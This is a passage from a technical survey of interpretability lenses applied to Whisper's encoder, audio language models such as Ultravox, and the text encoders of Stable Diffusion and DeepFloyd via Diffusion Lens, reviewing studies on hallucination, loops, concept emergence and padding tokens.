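Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, applied the same procedure to Whisper-large-v3 under the name Encoder Lens, using 400 recordings in English, Spanish and Chinese. Layers 0 to 22 of the model's 32 encoder layers mostly gave empty strings or stray punctuation. From about layer 20 to 27, some readouts began like the recording but continued differently. For a recording that begins "Yes, I need repose", the layer-26 readout was "Yes, I need to go to the bathroom." From layer 27 the decoder often got stuck in loops, which happened for about 60% of recordings at layer 30. Only the last two layers gave fluent, correct transcripts.

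The first 22 layers give empty readouts, but linear probes, which are simple classifiers trained on the hidden states, suggest that these layers still hold useful information. In *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis*, Billa (2026) probed Whisper's encoder as a control for another experiment. At layer 16, a linear probe accounted for 98% of the variation in loudness and 76% of the variation in pitch. A probe for the spoken characters scored 0.16 at layer 16 and 0.26 at the last layer, so a linear probe could already recover some of the text at layer 16.

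This decoder also usually produces some text when a recording contains no speech. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested the complete Whisper-large-v3 model on such recordings. It wrote words for 61.9% of 42 clips of room tone and 97.0% of 600 clips of music, and at least a punctuation mark for every clip. The empty readouts from early layers therefore look more like a reaction to unfamiliar vectors than the decoder's normal response to audio without speech.

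The best evidence about invented transcripts comes from a second decoder. Qwen2-Audio is a language model that accepts sound, and according to Glazer and colleagues it uses Whisper-large-v3's encoder with the weights frozen. When they stopped that encoder early, Qwen2-Audio produced "Kids are talking by the door" from at least one layer for 390 of the 400 recordings, across all three languages. The sentence may come from a dataset of acted emotional speech. If the two encoders are identical, their states are too, and the difference between Whisper's empty output and Qwen2-Audio's invented sentence comes entirely from what follows the encoder.

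Glazer and colleagues report that Qwen2-Audio transcribes reliably from the last five encoder layers, including the one where Whisper loops most. Their Spanish example, however, is still badly wrong at layer 28 and nearly perfect at layer 30. Layer 30 must therefore contain enough information for a good transcript, even though Whisper's own decoder can't produce one from it.

Whisper's encoder, like its decoder, seems to be biased toward what people are likely to say. Glazer and colleagues also built 700 spoken sentences in which an unlikely word replaces a likely one, such as "white lice" where a listener expects "white rice". The complete Whisper model wrote the likely word in 153 of them. The researchers then replaced the activations of single components with activations recorded on white noise. Changes inside the encoder restored the spoken word in 130 of the 153 cases, and changes inside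 the decoder did so in 126. Some of these successes may be luck, because the researchers tried many components.

### Causal tests of loops and hallucinations

A readout that loops doesn't show what causes the loop. Glazer and colleagues looked for the cause in the complete model, using 102 English and Japanese recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat itself. In each of the 32 decoder layers, they either zeroed the output of one component or replaced it with the output from a clean recording. Changing the self-attention or feed-forward parts had no measurable effect. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23 stopped 76% of the loops, and changing it in layer 18 stopped another 13%. Targeting just one of the 20 heads in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78%.

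A loop therefore looks like a failure of the connection between decoder and encoder. *Do LLM Decoders Listen Fairly?* (2026) also supports this. With 30% of the audio masked, Whisper-small inserted 51,797 extra words, and 86% of the insertions were repetition loops. Wav2Vec2, a recogniser without a language-model decoder, had under 2% repetition among its insertions. But a language-model decoder isn't enough to cause loops, since Qwen3 has one and hardly looped. Granite-Speech, which compresses its audio heavily before the language model receives it, reached 49% to 57% repetition.

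Text invented over noise seems to have a different cause from loops. *Calm-Whisper* (2025) masked the decoder's self-attention heads one at a time, by head number, and played the model city noises. Masking any of eight heads reduced hallucination, in one case by more than 30%, while masking any of the other twelve increased it. Self-attention therefore affects this kind of hallucination, though it had no measurable effect on loops.

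Whisper's decoder may encode the absence of speech even when it writes a sentence. Glazer and colleagues trained linear probes on the decoder's states at the end of the transcript, and the probes separated speech from non-speech perfectly in layers 10 to 28. But the decoder has already written its text by then, and Zolkepli found that Whisper's invented text comes from a limited set of stock phrases, so the probes could be detecting those phrases instead of the missing speech. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) proposes using such differences by removing the directions associated with invented transcripts from the decoder's states whenever Whisper's own estimate of the probability of speech is low.

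### Audio tokens inside a language model

Many newer systems pass sound to an ordinary language model through an adapter, as LLaVA does with images. Unlike Whisper's encoder states, the resulting audio tokens have a residual stream that ends at an unembedding matrix, so the logit lens can read each token separately. This avoids the risk that a decoder will produce a fluent but made-up sentence. The weak point of this method, as with image tokens, is the trained-position assumption.

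This problem doesn't arise at text positions. In *AudioLens*, Yang, Ho and colleagues (2025) gave three audio language models prompts such as "The speaker's gender is" and applied the logit lens at "is". They scored each layer by whether the correct label ranked above the alternatives, using 500 recordings each for gender, language, emotion and animal sounds. The score generally rose with depth when the model answered correctly, but peaked in some layer and then collapsed when it answered incorrectly. The collapse is partly built into the design, since a wrong answer means a score of zero at the last layer, but the peaks show that the correct label was sometimes ahead in earlier layers.

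A follow-up attention knockout stopped "is" from attending to the audio tokens. Accuracy dropped in most cases, so the states at the earlier prompt words did not contain enough information about the sound. In another experiment, adding the state from a promising layer back in five layers later improved one model's accuracy at recognizing animals by 16.3% in relative terms. That model had been right about 19% of the time, so the gain was roughly three percentage points.

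Billa read the audio positions in Ultravox, which is built on Llama 3.1 8B, and measured the share of readout tokens that occur anywhere in the true transcript. This share stayed near zero up to layer 12, then rose to 0.08 at layer 20 and 0.34 at layer 31. Where the audio mentioned the House of Commons on 27 April 1992, the readout included "the House of Commons in July".

Billa then gave the layer-31 text to a separate copy of Llama and compared its answers with Ultravox's. The answers agreed almost perfectly on news topics, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.94 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance), but kappa was only 0.14 on the sentiment of film reviews. A few keywords are enough to identify a topic, whereas losing a single "not" can reverse a review's sentiment. The agreement on topics doesn't show that Ultravox uses this text, since almost no layers remain after layer 31 to process it.

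A stronger test erased the directions in the hidden states that predict text. Ultravox's accuracy on news topics fell from 82.9% to 0%, while erasing the same number of random directions left it at 78.9%. Billa concludes that the model needs an internal transcript. But the erasure also applied while the model was writing its answer. Accuracy on the two-way sentiment task fell to 0%, where guessing would give about 50%, so the model had evidently stopped producing usable answers. Erasing the directions only at audio positions would be a fairer test.

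The trained-position assumption holds in a different way for the models in *Interleaved Speech Language Models Latently Work In Text* (Sternberg, Maimon and Adi, 2026). These models turn speech into discrete units and learn to predict the next token in sequences that switch between speech units and text. Every speech position therefore has a training target, usually another speech unit, and the models are not trained to transcribe. Yet in a model based on Llama 3.2 3B, the logit lens favoured speech units in the first layers, text in layers 2 to 25, and speech units again at the end.

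For 62% of spoken words, the word itself was among the lens's top ten tokens at some layer and position within the word. This criterion is generous, but control words of similar frequency scored much lower. Some readouts follow the sound as it arrives, so "Pakistan" first appears as "pack" and "kingdom" as "king". The lens also picks up predictions, returning "London" after a spoken "The capital of the United Kingdom is". *Overcoming State Inertia in Full-Duplex Spoken Language Models via Activation Steering* (2026) found the same in a model that listens and speaks at once, where middle layers gave "cons" when the user had said only "pros and".

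Sternberg and colleagues trained variants of their model to find out which parts of training produce the transcription. Their model, which started from a trained text model and saw mixed sequences, recovered 49% of words. A variant trained without mixed sequences recovered 4%, and one trained on mixed sequences from a random start recovered 2%. Models that transcribed more also did better on spoken factual questions (a rank correlation of 0.70), but nobody has yet tested whether strengthening or blocking the hidden transcript in these models changes their answers.

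## Diffusion Lens on the text encoders of Stable Diffusion and DeepFloyd

Diffusion Lens stops an encoder early, as DecoderLens does, but passes the intermediate states to an image generator instead of a text decoder. The generator produces a complete picture even when the states specify very little.

### Drawing an intermediate layer

Toker and colleagues use only the model's existing weights. For the prompt "a dik-dik" (a small African antelope), the procedure is as follows.

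1. The text encoder splits the prompt into tokens, adds padding tokens up to a fixed length, and processes all of them up to layer l.
2. Every resulting vector, padding included, goes through the encoder's final layer normalisation.
3. The generator turns random noise, which depends on a number called the seed, into a picture. At each denoising step, its cross-attention layers read the vectors from step 2.

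In symbols:

I = Diff(ln_f(h^l))

Here h^l stands for the vectors of all positions after layer l, ln_f is the final normalisation, Diff is the whole denoising process and I is the generated image. At the last layer, the formula gives the model's ordinary output.

Unlike many language models, CLIP's text encoder does not mask its padding tokens. *Uncovering the Text Embedding in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2024) explains that these padding positions pick up information from the words. Leaving them out would remove part of the generator's usual input.

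As with DecoderLens, the readout belongs to the whole prompt and can't be traced to one token. The nameable-content assumption gives way to a different one, that the state holds something one can draw. Toker and colleagues checked their questions by hand to make sure that none asked about abstract qualities such as "beautiful". (*Decoding Vision Transformers* (2025) adapts the idea to image encoders.)

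### Why the normalisation has to stay

When Toker and colleagues skipped the final normalisation and gave the generator the raw states, the pictures were meaningless. NovelAI, a company that sells AI writing and image tools, had already found in 2022 that Stable Diffusion could use the second-to-last layer of CLIP's encoder only if the final normalisation was applied first. Even then, the pictures were slightly less accurate.

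The likely reason is that the size of the text vectors affects how cross-attention divides its weights. If two tokens normally score 2 and 1, they get weights of 73% and 27%. If the vectors are ten times too small, the weights become 52% and 48%, and the generator barely distinguishes between the tokens. If they are ten times too large, the first token gets almost all the weight.

Won, Yazdan Parast and colleagues (2026), in *Intermediate Text Representation Guided Text-to-Image Generation for Enhancing One-and-Only Alignment*, measured how well the normalisation works. They compared the values in intermediate and final states over 100 prompts, using the Wasserstein distance, which is how far one distribution has to shift to become the other. The normalisation cut the distance from 0.20 to 0.05. Matching the mean and spread of each sample directly cut it further, to 0.03, but in their example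 this also made the tokens' vectors more alike, so each word's own content stood out less.

However, a good match in values doesn't imply a match in directions. The rotated state in the first section's toy example has the same length as the correct one, and no rescaling would repair it. Diffusion Lens therefore still relies on the shared-coordinates assumption.

The evidence on that assumption is limited. For one prompt in Stable Diffusion 2.1, Won and colleagues found that similarity to the final state rose quickly over the first few layers and then levelled off. NovelAI repeats a claim that the values in an earlier CLIP encoder instead change abruptly at the last layer, in preparation for the single vector that CLIP compares with images. Both claims may be right, since they concern different encoders.

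### Judging the pictures

Toker and colleagues tested Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd. They generated images from every fourth text-encoder layer with four seeds, which gave 28 images per prompt for DeepFloyd and 24 for Stable Diffusion. They built most prompts from templates and lists of objects, and took others from the human-written captions in the COCO photo dataset.

Ten annotators and GPT-4V, an OpenAI model from 2023 that accepts images, answered about 66,560 yes-or-no questions about the pictures, such as "Does the cat appear in the image?". GPT-4V gave 37% of the answers. A second person answered a tenth of the questions that humans had answered, so agreement can be measured with Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce.

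| Question | Two people | Person and GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|
| Is one of the two objects present? | 0.48 | 0.64 |
| Is the relation correct? | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| Is one of the colours present? | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| Is the common animal present? | 0.87 | 0.67 |
| Is the uncommon animal present? | 0.81 | 0.72 |
| Is the uncommon animal's class present? | 0.60 | 0.81 |
| Questions on nouns in COCO captions | 0.70 | 0.60 |

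Annotators agreed least on whether an object was present. Toker and colleagues attribute this to early layers, where two objects often blend into one. The answers are therefore least reliable at the layers where an object first appears, which most of the experiments try to locate. The instructions also told annotators to be generous with "yes", so some objects may seem to appear earlier than they would under stricter judging. For prompts with two coloured objects, the human answers varied so much that the researchers added 40 prompts judged by GPT-4V to the 40 judged by people.

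### A bag of concepts

In DeepFloyd, more complex prompts needed more layers before the picture was right.

| Prompt | Layers at which correct pictures emerge | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One object | 4 to 16 | "A cow" is complete by layer 8 |
| One coloured object | 16 to 20 | "A yellow dolphin" is correct from layer 16 |
| Two coloured objects | 20 to 24 | "A pink snail and an orange donut" is correct at layer 24 |

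Some of this delay would occur even if combining concepts took no extra work. A picture of two coloured objects counts as correct only if both objects and both colours are right. If each part independently had a 70% chance of being right at some layer, a picture of one object would be correct 70% of the time, one coloured object 49%, and two coloured objects 24%.

The separate questions about objects and colours show that these parts are often all present before they are correctly combined. In one example, a raccoon and a rocket both appear in the earlier pictures, along with patches of pink and blue, but the rocket turns blue only at the last layer. For "A cake on a cloud", layer 8 gives a cake with a cloud as decoration, layer 20 gives a cake with clouds of frosting, and only the final layer puts the cake on the cloud.

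Toker and colleagues call the early stage a "bag of concepts", in which the state holds the concepts without clear relations between them. In DeepFloyd's encoder both colours often appear early, whereas in Stable Diffusion's the two objects appear before the two colours. The stage resembles layer 3 of the small logic model, where each variable had a plausible value but the values did not reflect the XOR between them.

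### Which noun comes first

When a caption has two nouns, one of them often appears in the pictures several layers before the other. Toker and colleagues tested whether grammar or word order determines which appears first. They ran 63,000 COCO captions through a parser and kept those in which one noun depends grammatically on the other. The governing noun comes first in "a bowl on a table", where "table" depends on "bowl", and second in "a kitchen table". They sampled 40 captions of each type.

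| Encoder | Governing noun's place in the caption | First noun appears earlier | Second noun appears earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | First | 50.8% | 33.9% |
| T5 (DeepFloyd) | Second | 35.5% | 51.6% |
| CLIP (Stable Diffusion) | First | 58.4% | 23.8% |
| CLIP (Stable Diffusion) | Second | 54.9% | 27.9% |

In the remaining cases, both nouns appear at the same layer. With T5, the governing noun tends to appear earlier regardless of its position in the caption, while with CLIP, the first noun tends to appear earlier regardless of its grammatical role.

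The CLIP result is firmer than the T5 result. In CLIP, the first noun leads by 31 percentage points over both types of caption, with a standard error of about 10 points if each of the 80 captions counts once. In T5, the governing noun leads by only about 16 points, with a similar standard error, so its lead could be chance. Counting the four seeds as independent samples would halve the errors, but four pictures from the same caption are hardly independent. The order isn't always stable either. In 11.9% of DeepFloyd cases, the object that appeared first vanished at a later layer while the other took over.

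Toker and colleagues suggest that the training objective may explain the difference, since T5 learned language modelling and CLIP learned to match captions with images. They also mention architecture and data. Architecture offers a simple explanation for CLIP, because its text encoder has a causal mask that lets each token draw only on the tokens before it. *ReFACT* (Arad, Orgad and Belinkov, 2023) points out that only the end-of-sequence token can collect information from the entire prompt. The mask also keeps information about the second noun out of the first noun's vector, while the second noun's vector can mix with the first from layer 1. T5's encoder reads in both directions, so it has no such asymmetry.

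### Animals and famous faces

To test how the encoders retrieve knowledge, Toker and colleagues compared 20 common animals with 27 uncommon ones. The common animals' Wikipedia pages had at least 1,500 visits a day, and the uncommon animals' pages had fewer than 800. The common names also occur more often in the captions of LAION-2B, a dataset often used to train image generators. Common animals such as the kangaroo appeared in the images as early as layer 8, while images of uncommon ones such as the dik-dik mostly became accurate in the top layers.

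The two lists differ in more than frequency. Tokenisers tend to split rare names into more pieces, which may cause a delay here, as it may have done for lowercase country names in Flan-T5. Some of the uncommon names also have other meanings ("pike", "copperhead") or contain ordinary words ("spoonbill", "bearded dragon"). A recognisable image of a dik-dik also has to distinguish it from other small antelopes, while almost any image of a chicken is recognisable, although the common list includes several dog breeds that need similar precision.

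For the uncommon animals, annotators also answered whether the picture showed any animal and whether it showed the right broad class, such as a mammal or a bird. In DeepFloyd, the pictures from successive layers showed first an animal, then one of the right class, then the right species. The curves for Stable Diffusion looked similar, but in individual sequences of pictures, the first meaningful one usually resembled the final animal already, and later layers mainly refined it.

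Pictures of 30 celebrities developed in the same order. They first showed a person, then someone of the right gender with the right hair and clothes. The facial features that made the celebrity recognisable appeared only in the final layers.

The order of these steps partly follows from logic. A picture that shows a tarsier also shows a mammal and an animal, so "animal" can never come later than "tarsier". The gap of several layers between them still needs explaining.

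### Pictures that go wrong at the end

All the main results come from prompts whose last-layer pictures were all correct. This selection makes sense if the aim is to follow a successful computation, but it affects the curves. Suppose that every layer from 12 onward held the same content and that each picture succeeded 70% of the time by luck. Keeping only the prompts whose final pictures were all correct would produce a curve that stays at 70% and jumps to 100% at the last layer. Using the same seeds at every layer would reduce this effect, because the layers would partly share the luck. The effect should be largest for two coloured objects, which had the highest failure rate and also seemed to need the most layers.

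Toker and colleagues analysed the failed prompts separately. For most types of prompt, 10% to 25% of the final pictures were wrong. With simple prompts (a relation or one coloured object), an earlier layer gave a correct picture in about 80% of these failures. With celebrities and uncommon animals, earlier layers rarely did, presumably because the model lacked the knowledge altogether.

The 80% is weaker evidence that the last layers damage the state than it looks, because the earlier layers get several attempts at a correct picture and the final layer gets only one. If each of six earlier layers had an independent 25% chance of a correct picture, at least one would succeed 82% of the time. A fairer test would generate six more pictures from the final layer with new seeds and count how often at least one of them is correct.

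Some outside evidence suggests that CLIP's last layer makes it harder to assign colours to the right objects. When NovelAI trained its generator on last-layer states, the red in "Hatsune Miku, Red Dress" tended to spread to the character's hair and eyes until a certain point in training. Training on the second-to-last layer reduced the problem, though the company gives no figures.

Won and colleagues based a remedy on the same idea. During the first denoising steps, they add the encoder's first-layer states, scaled by 0.2, to its final states. They tested this on 504 prompts that contradict the known appearance of a unique subject, such as "Knitted Mona Lisa". They scored each picture by the probability, according to a vision-language model, that it matches the prompt. The score rose from 0.625 to 0.707 in Stable Diffusion 3.0, but only from 0.596 to 0.621 in Stable Diffusion 2.1, the version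 that Toker and colleagues studied. Early states seem to help with attributes that the ordinary picture misses, but the effect is small for the Stable Diffusion 2.1 encoder.

Prompts with two coloured objects fail in two ways that look the same in the final picture. For "A green cat and a blue rocket", earlier layers produce a green cat and a blue rocket in separate pictures, and the final layer fails to combine them. For "A black bird and a green bear", the bear is black at every layer, perhaps because "black bear" is a common phrase. Toker and colleagues counted both kinds of failure among prompts that failed at least 75% of the time. In 40% of DeepFloyd's failures and 70% of Stable Diffusion's, at least one object never appeared correctly in the pictures from earlier layers. In the rest, each object had its correct colour at some layer.

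This result is useful for repairing such a model because the two failures need different remedies. However, it doesn't show whether to repair the encoder or the generator. The encoder may have lost the word "green", or the generator may have received it and drawn a black bear anyway.

### What the generator supplies

The prompt "a cow" doesn't specify a background, a camera angle or the lighting. The generator fills these in from the random noise and from what it has learned about how pictures usually look.

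Using several seeds helps identify which details of a picture come from the noise. If grass appears in one picture out of four, it probably came from the seed. If it appears in all four, it could come from the encoder's state or from the generator's tendency to draw cows on grass, and more seeds won't distinguish between these two causes.

Won and colleagues give a formal description of a related problem that suggests a better test. Let A be an object and b an attribute in the prompt. The model ignores b when

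D_KL(p(x | A, b) || p(x | A)) ≈ 0

where x is the partly denoised picture, and the Kullback–Leibler divergence, D_KL, measures how much two probability distributions differ. In words, the pictures come out the same with or without the attribute. Their example is the prompt "Earth is a {color} planet", for which Stable Diffusion 3.0 tends to draw the usual blue-green Earth or to put the colour somewhere else. By the same reasoning, a blue Earth in a lens picture is no evidence that the layer encodes "blue", because the generator would have drawn it anyway. A purple Earth is good evidence for "purple".

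By this standard, the experiments on combining concepts are better evidence than those on knowledge. The generator does not normally draw pink snails or blue rockets, so the colour of a pink snail at layer 24 must come from the state. When a kangaroo appears at layer 8, the state may hold the animal's shape, or only its name in a form that the generator recognises. As in the Bogotá example with Flan-T5, the part of the model that produces the readout was also trained on the facts.

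The generator can also exaggerate what it receives. Image generators normally use classifier-free guidance, which runs the network at each step with and without the prompt and then amplifies the difference:

ε̂ = ε(z, c, t) + α(ε(z, c, t) − ε(z, t))

Here z is the noisy picture, c the text states, t the step, ε the predicted noise and α the strength of the guidance. Guidance can therefore turn a faint trace of an object in the text states into a clear object in the picture, and how faint the trace can be depends on α. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Study of Decoder-Only LLMs for Text-to-Image Generation*, found that guidance strength may affect how well pictures match their prompts more than the choice of text encoder. The layer at which an object "emerges" thus depends partly on guidance strength, which is set outside the encoder.

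Braunstein, Toneva and Ilg (2025), in *CLIP is All You Need for Human-like Semantic Representations in Stable Diffusion*, argue that the generator contributes little knowledge of its own, and that CLIP supplies the meaning while the diffusion model acts as a visual decoder. They gave Stable Diffusion the names of 1,000 objects and trained linear probes to predict how people had rated each object on 229 questions, such as "Is it dangerous?". The probes' average error was lowest at the last layer of CLIP's text encoder and significantly higher throughout the generator.

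The probes show that CLIP's final state contains a lot of information about an object. They are weaker evidence about the generator, because linear probes are bad at recovering information that is spread over an image. Braunstein and colleagues give this explanation for why an object's size is hard to recover from the generator's output. Even in CLIP, the probes made larger errors on questions about physical properties than on other questions, so the generator could still supply part of an object's appearance.

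### Late computation or late compatibility

As with DecoderLens, when a result first appears in the readout at a late layer, the encoder may have computed it there or only changed its format there. For example, the encoder may have combined "yellow" and "dolphin" by layer 8 but not put the combination in a form the generator could use until layer 16.

Won and colleagues argue that early states are richer because, by the data processing inequality, later layers can't gain information about the prompt. But the inequality shows only that early states contain at least as much of this information as later ones, since later layers might preserve all of it. Later layers can still use knowledge in their weights to turn a name into visual features.

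Comparing different prompts at the same layer gives better evidence. At layer 8, the generator can already draw a cow from T5's states, but not a yellow dolphin. A general mismatch in format would have affected the cow too, so the failure with the dolphin needs a more specific explanation. The encoder may not yet have joined colour and animal, or a mismatch may damage such finer information first.

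Training a new generator for each layer is the cleanest way to separate what a layer has computed from whether the generator can read its states. Wang and colleagues did this with a frozen Mistral 7B as the text encoder. They trained each generator, of the Stable Diffusion 2 type, from scratch on the states of a single layer, which took about a week on 32 GPUs. They then generated pictures for 1,600 prompts and scored them by asking GPT-4o whether each picture matched its prompt.

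| Text encoder and layer | Score |
|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, layer 0 | 0.375 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 15 | 0.725 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 32 | 0.710 |
| Mistral 7B, layer 33 (last) | 0.675 |
| T5-XXL, last layer | 0.741 |
| T5-XXL, average of all normalised layers | 0.747 |

The poor result at layer 0 can't come from a mismatch, because that generator was trained only on layer-0 states. The encoder's layers therefore do processing that the generator can't replace. But the middle layer did better than the last one, so Mistral does most of the useful processing in its first half. Wang and colleagues think its later layers specialise in predicting the next token.

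Wang and colleagues didn't test any single middle layer of T5, DeepFloyd's encoder, but they found that averaging all of its layers hardly improved on the last layer alone (scores vary randomly by up to 0.003). If T5's last layers often destroyed a correct combination of objects and colours, a generator with access to the earlier layers should do noticeably better. This is only indirect evidence, because averaging may blur what individual layers hold, but it suggests that many of DeepFloyd's "success then failure" cases come from luck or from the generator.

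For CLIP, the probes of Braunstein and colleagues serve a similar purpose. Each layer had its own probe, so a change of format alone shouldn't affect the results much. The error was lowest at the last layer, which suggests that CLIP keeps processing the properties of single objects up to the end. The study provides no evidence about colours and relations, because every prompt was a single noun.

### Gradual or localised knowledge

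Toker and colleagues conclude that text encoders retrieve knowledge gradually, with some of the information distributed across layers. They contrast this with a view from research on GPT-style language models, in which the MLPs of particular layers store facts like entries in a key-value table. The works they cite for this localised view include *ReFACT*, which updates facts in image generators by editing CLIP's text encoder.

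The best evidence for localisation in these models comes from causal tracing. In *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Basu, Zhao and colleagues (2023) first generated an image from a prompt with Stable Diffusion. They then added noise to the embedding of the subject, such as "Van Gogh", so that the picture lost the style. Finally, they copied the activations of one component from the normal run into the noisy run and checked whether the style returned. Many components of the generator could restore part of the picture, but in CLIP's text encoder only the first self-attention layer could, at the last token of the subject.

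*On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (Basu, Rezaei and colleagues, 2024), a follow-up, covers the same two models as Diffusion Lens. It found a single such state in Stable Diffusion 2.1 but none in DeepFloyd's T5 encoder. This fits the individual pictures that Toker and colleagues examined, in which the final animal appeared almost at once with CLIP and in steps with T5. The two lines of research disagree less than their general claims suggest, and the difference between the encoders may matter more than the choice between the theories.

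Neither method shows directly where a model stores what a dik-dik looks like. The first self-attention layer is the first place where the parts of a name can combine, for example when the vector for "Gogh" takes in information from "Van". Restoring this layer may only restore the name, which later layers or the generator then use to look up the style. Basu and colleagues could remove styles and update facts in under a second by editing only this layer, but an edit that changed the name would have the same effect by redirecting a later lookup.

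The gradual curves have a similar weakness because they show the percentage of correct pictures at each layer, averaged over many prompts. If the dik-dik appeared suddenly at layer 12, the tarsier at layer 16 and the saola at layer 20, the average would rise smoothly even though no single animal emerged gradually. The sequences from "animal" to "mammal" to species within one prompt are better evidence of gradual emergence, but they could also come from a few localised lookups, each adding one piece. Generating images from only every fourth layer makes it harder to tell a sudden change from a gradual one.

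Researchers could distinguish these possibilities in T5 by ablating the MLP of one layer at a time and using Diffusion Lens to generate an image from each later layer. If a single layer stores the knowledge of the species, removing its MLP should leave a generic antelope in every later image, while removing any other layer's MLP should have little effect. If the knowledge is distributed across layers, each removal should make the final image of the dik-dik slightly worse.

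## Image generators with padding tokens, several text encoders or joint attention

Diffusion Lens replaces the final states of one text encoder with states from an earlier layer. In Stable Diffusion 2.1 and DeepFloyd, those final states are the generator's only information about the prompt. Many newer generators take text from several encoders, keep updating the text states during image generation, or use a language model whose last layer isn't its best representation of the prompt. A lens for these models has to replace different states, and sometimes several at once. Even in the older generators, most of the replaced states are usually at padding positions, and it isn't obvious whether these affect the image.

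### What the padding carries

Stable Diffusion XL (SDXL) pads every prompt to 77 tokens. FLUX, a family of image generators from Black Forest Labs, pads it to 512. Toker, Galil and colleagues (2025), in *Padding Tone*, tested whether generators use these extra positions. They encoded each prompt with its padding, and separately encoded a prompt made only of padding. The second run gives "clean pads", which have typical values but no information about the prompt. They then generated pictures from two mixtures:

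words only = [states of the prompt's words, clean pads]

padding only = [clean pads, states of the prompt's own padding]

If the padding carries nothing useful, the first mixture should give the usual picture and the second an unrelated one. The researchers used 500 prompts with 10 seeds each. The table shows the Kernel Inception Distance between each set of pictures and the set produced from the full prompts, where a lower value means the sets are more similar.

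| Generator | Text encoder while the generator trained | Words only | Padding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2 | Frozen | 0.02 | 31.09 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Frozen | 0.01 | 15.74 |
| FLUX | Frozen | 0.01 | 14.52 |
| LDM | Trained | 0.88 | 4.53 |
| LLaMA-UNet | Trained | 7.37 | 0.48 |

When the text encoder is frozen, its outputs at the padding positions contain nothing the generator needs. SDXL, whose encoders are also frozen, gave the same result. CLIP's padding positions pick up some information from the words (see the previous section), but Stable Diffusion 2 evidently makes little use of it.

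LLaMA-UNet, which joins the language model LLaMA to an image generator, behaves in the opposite way. Its padding alone gives better pictures than its words alone. Most of the padding's content is in the positions closest to the words. Pictures from the first fifth of the padding had a CLIP score (a measure of how well a picture matches its prompt) of 0.30, against 0.23 for the second fifth and 0.17 for the third. Training for image generation seems to have put at least some of this content in the padding, because fewer padding positions carried content when the researchers scaled down the weight changes from that training.

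This is mostly good news for Diffusion Lens, since Stable Diffusion 2.1 has a frozen encoder. DeepFloyd wasn't among the six models, but it uses a frozen T5, as do FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3. A lens on a model like LLaMA-UNet would have to keep the padding, and its images would be harder to interpret. They might improve with depth only because the prompt's content spreads to more of the positions the generator has learned to use.

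All these swaps took place at the encoder's output, so they don't show what the padding does at layer 8. To find out, one could take clean pads from layer 8 of a padding-only run and generate the same two mixtures there.

*Padding Tone* also tested Stable Diffusion 2 with only CLIP's end-of-sequence token kept and every other token replaced by a clean pad. The CLIP score fell only from 0.33 to 0.31, so that token is nearly enough by this measure, though the measure uses CLIP itself and may miss finer errors. The result doesn't show that the generator normally relies on that token. But when an object first appears in a lens picture at layer 12, only the end-of-sequence token may have changed, and the object word's own vector may have been ready much earlier.

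### Several encoders and a summary vector

SDXL has two text encoders, both from the CLIP family. For each token, it takes the second-to-last layer's vector from each encoder and joins the two end to end, giving 2,048 numbers, 768 of them from the smaller encoder (Podell, English and colleagues, 2023, *SDXL*). The generator also receives a single pooled vector from the larger encoder that summarizes the whole prompt.

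Stable Diffusion 3 adds T5 to two CLIP encoders. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (Esser, Kulal and colleagues, 2024) explains that the pooled vector and the current denoising step together control a modulation mechanism, which rescales activations throughout the generator. The paper adds that the pooled vector retains only coarse information, so the generator also needs the token states. FLUX.1 instead takes its token states from T5 and its pooled vector from CLIP, according to *DifFRACT* (2026).

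| Generator | Source of the token states | Source of the pooled vector |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | One CLIP encoder | None |
| SDXL | Two CLIP encoders, second-to-last layers | The larger CLIP encoder |
| Stable Diffusion 3 | Two CLIP encoders and T5 | CLIP |
| FLUX.1 | T5 | CLIP |

No published experiment seems to have run Diffusion Lens on SDXL or FLUX.1, but their designs show how the method would have to change. SDXL normally generates images from the second-to-last layer of its text encoders, so the lens should end there. The generator was not trained on token representations from the last layer, any more than on those from early layers. The lens formula should include the final normalisation only if the generator was trained with it.

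When a generator uses several text encoders of different depths, "layer 8" also falls at a different relative depth in each. One could vary the layer used from one encoder while giving the others an empty prompt, provided the generator still works with so little text. Giving the others the full prompt and using their final layers would be easier but would defeat the purpose, because the generator could get from them whatever content the first encoder's layer lacks.

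The pooled vector causes the same problem. If a lens replaces T5's states in FLUX.1 but leaves the pooled vector unchanged, the generator still receives CLIP's fully processed summary of the prompt, so a cow in the picture might come from that summary rather than from the replaced T5 states.

Won and colleagues ran something close to a lens on Stable Diffusion 3, and their results show how such leaks complicate interpretation. In one variant of their method, first-layer states from all three encoders entirely replace the final token states. The match between image and prompt did not get much worse. The score rose from 0.525 to 0.630 for landmarks in unusual materials ("Machu Picchu made of clay") and fell from 0.778 to 0.773 for prompts that defy common sense.

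This result does not show that one layer of encoding is enough, because the pooled vectors still came from the complete encoders and the final token states were used again after the first few denoising steps. The return to the final states may account for much of the result. Stable Diffusion 2.1 has no pooled vector, and the same replacement also left its score on the common-sense prompts almost unchanged (0.629 before, 0.632 after).

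Wang and colleagues tested what a pooled vector adds in ordinary use and found that it adds little. With one encoder the score stayed at 0.737, and with another it fell from 0.710 to 0.698. However, their generators always had complete token states, and the pooled vector may matter much more when a lens degrades those states. The safest choice is to give the generator the pooled vector of an empty prompt, so that any content in the picture must come from the token states.

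This problem may become less common. *i1* (2026), an open image generator, performed better with one strong encoder and a larger adapter than with several encoders combined. A lens on such a model would need to send the intermediate states through the adapter before they reach the generator.

### Text states that change during denoising

In Stable Diffusion 2.1, the text states stay fixed while the generator works, because information flows only from the text to the image. Esser and colleagues consider this arrangement "not ideal" and replaced it in Stable Diffusion 3 with joint attention, in which text tokens and image patches form one sequence:

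A = softmax([Q_txt, Q_img] [K_txt, K_img]ᵀ / √d)

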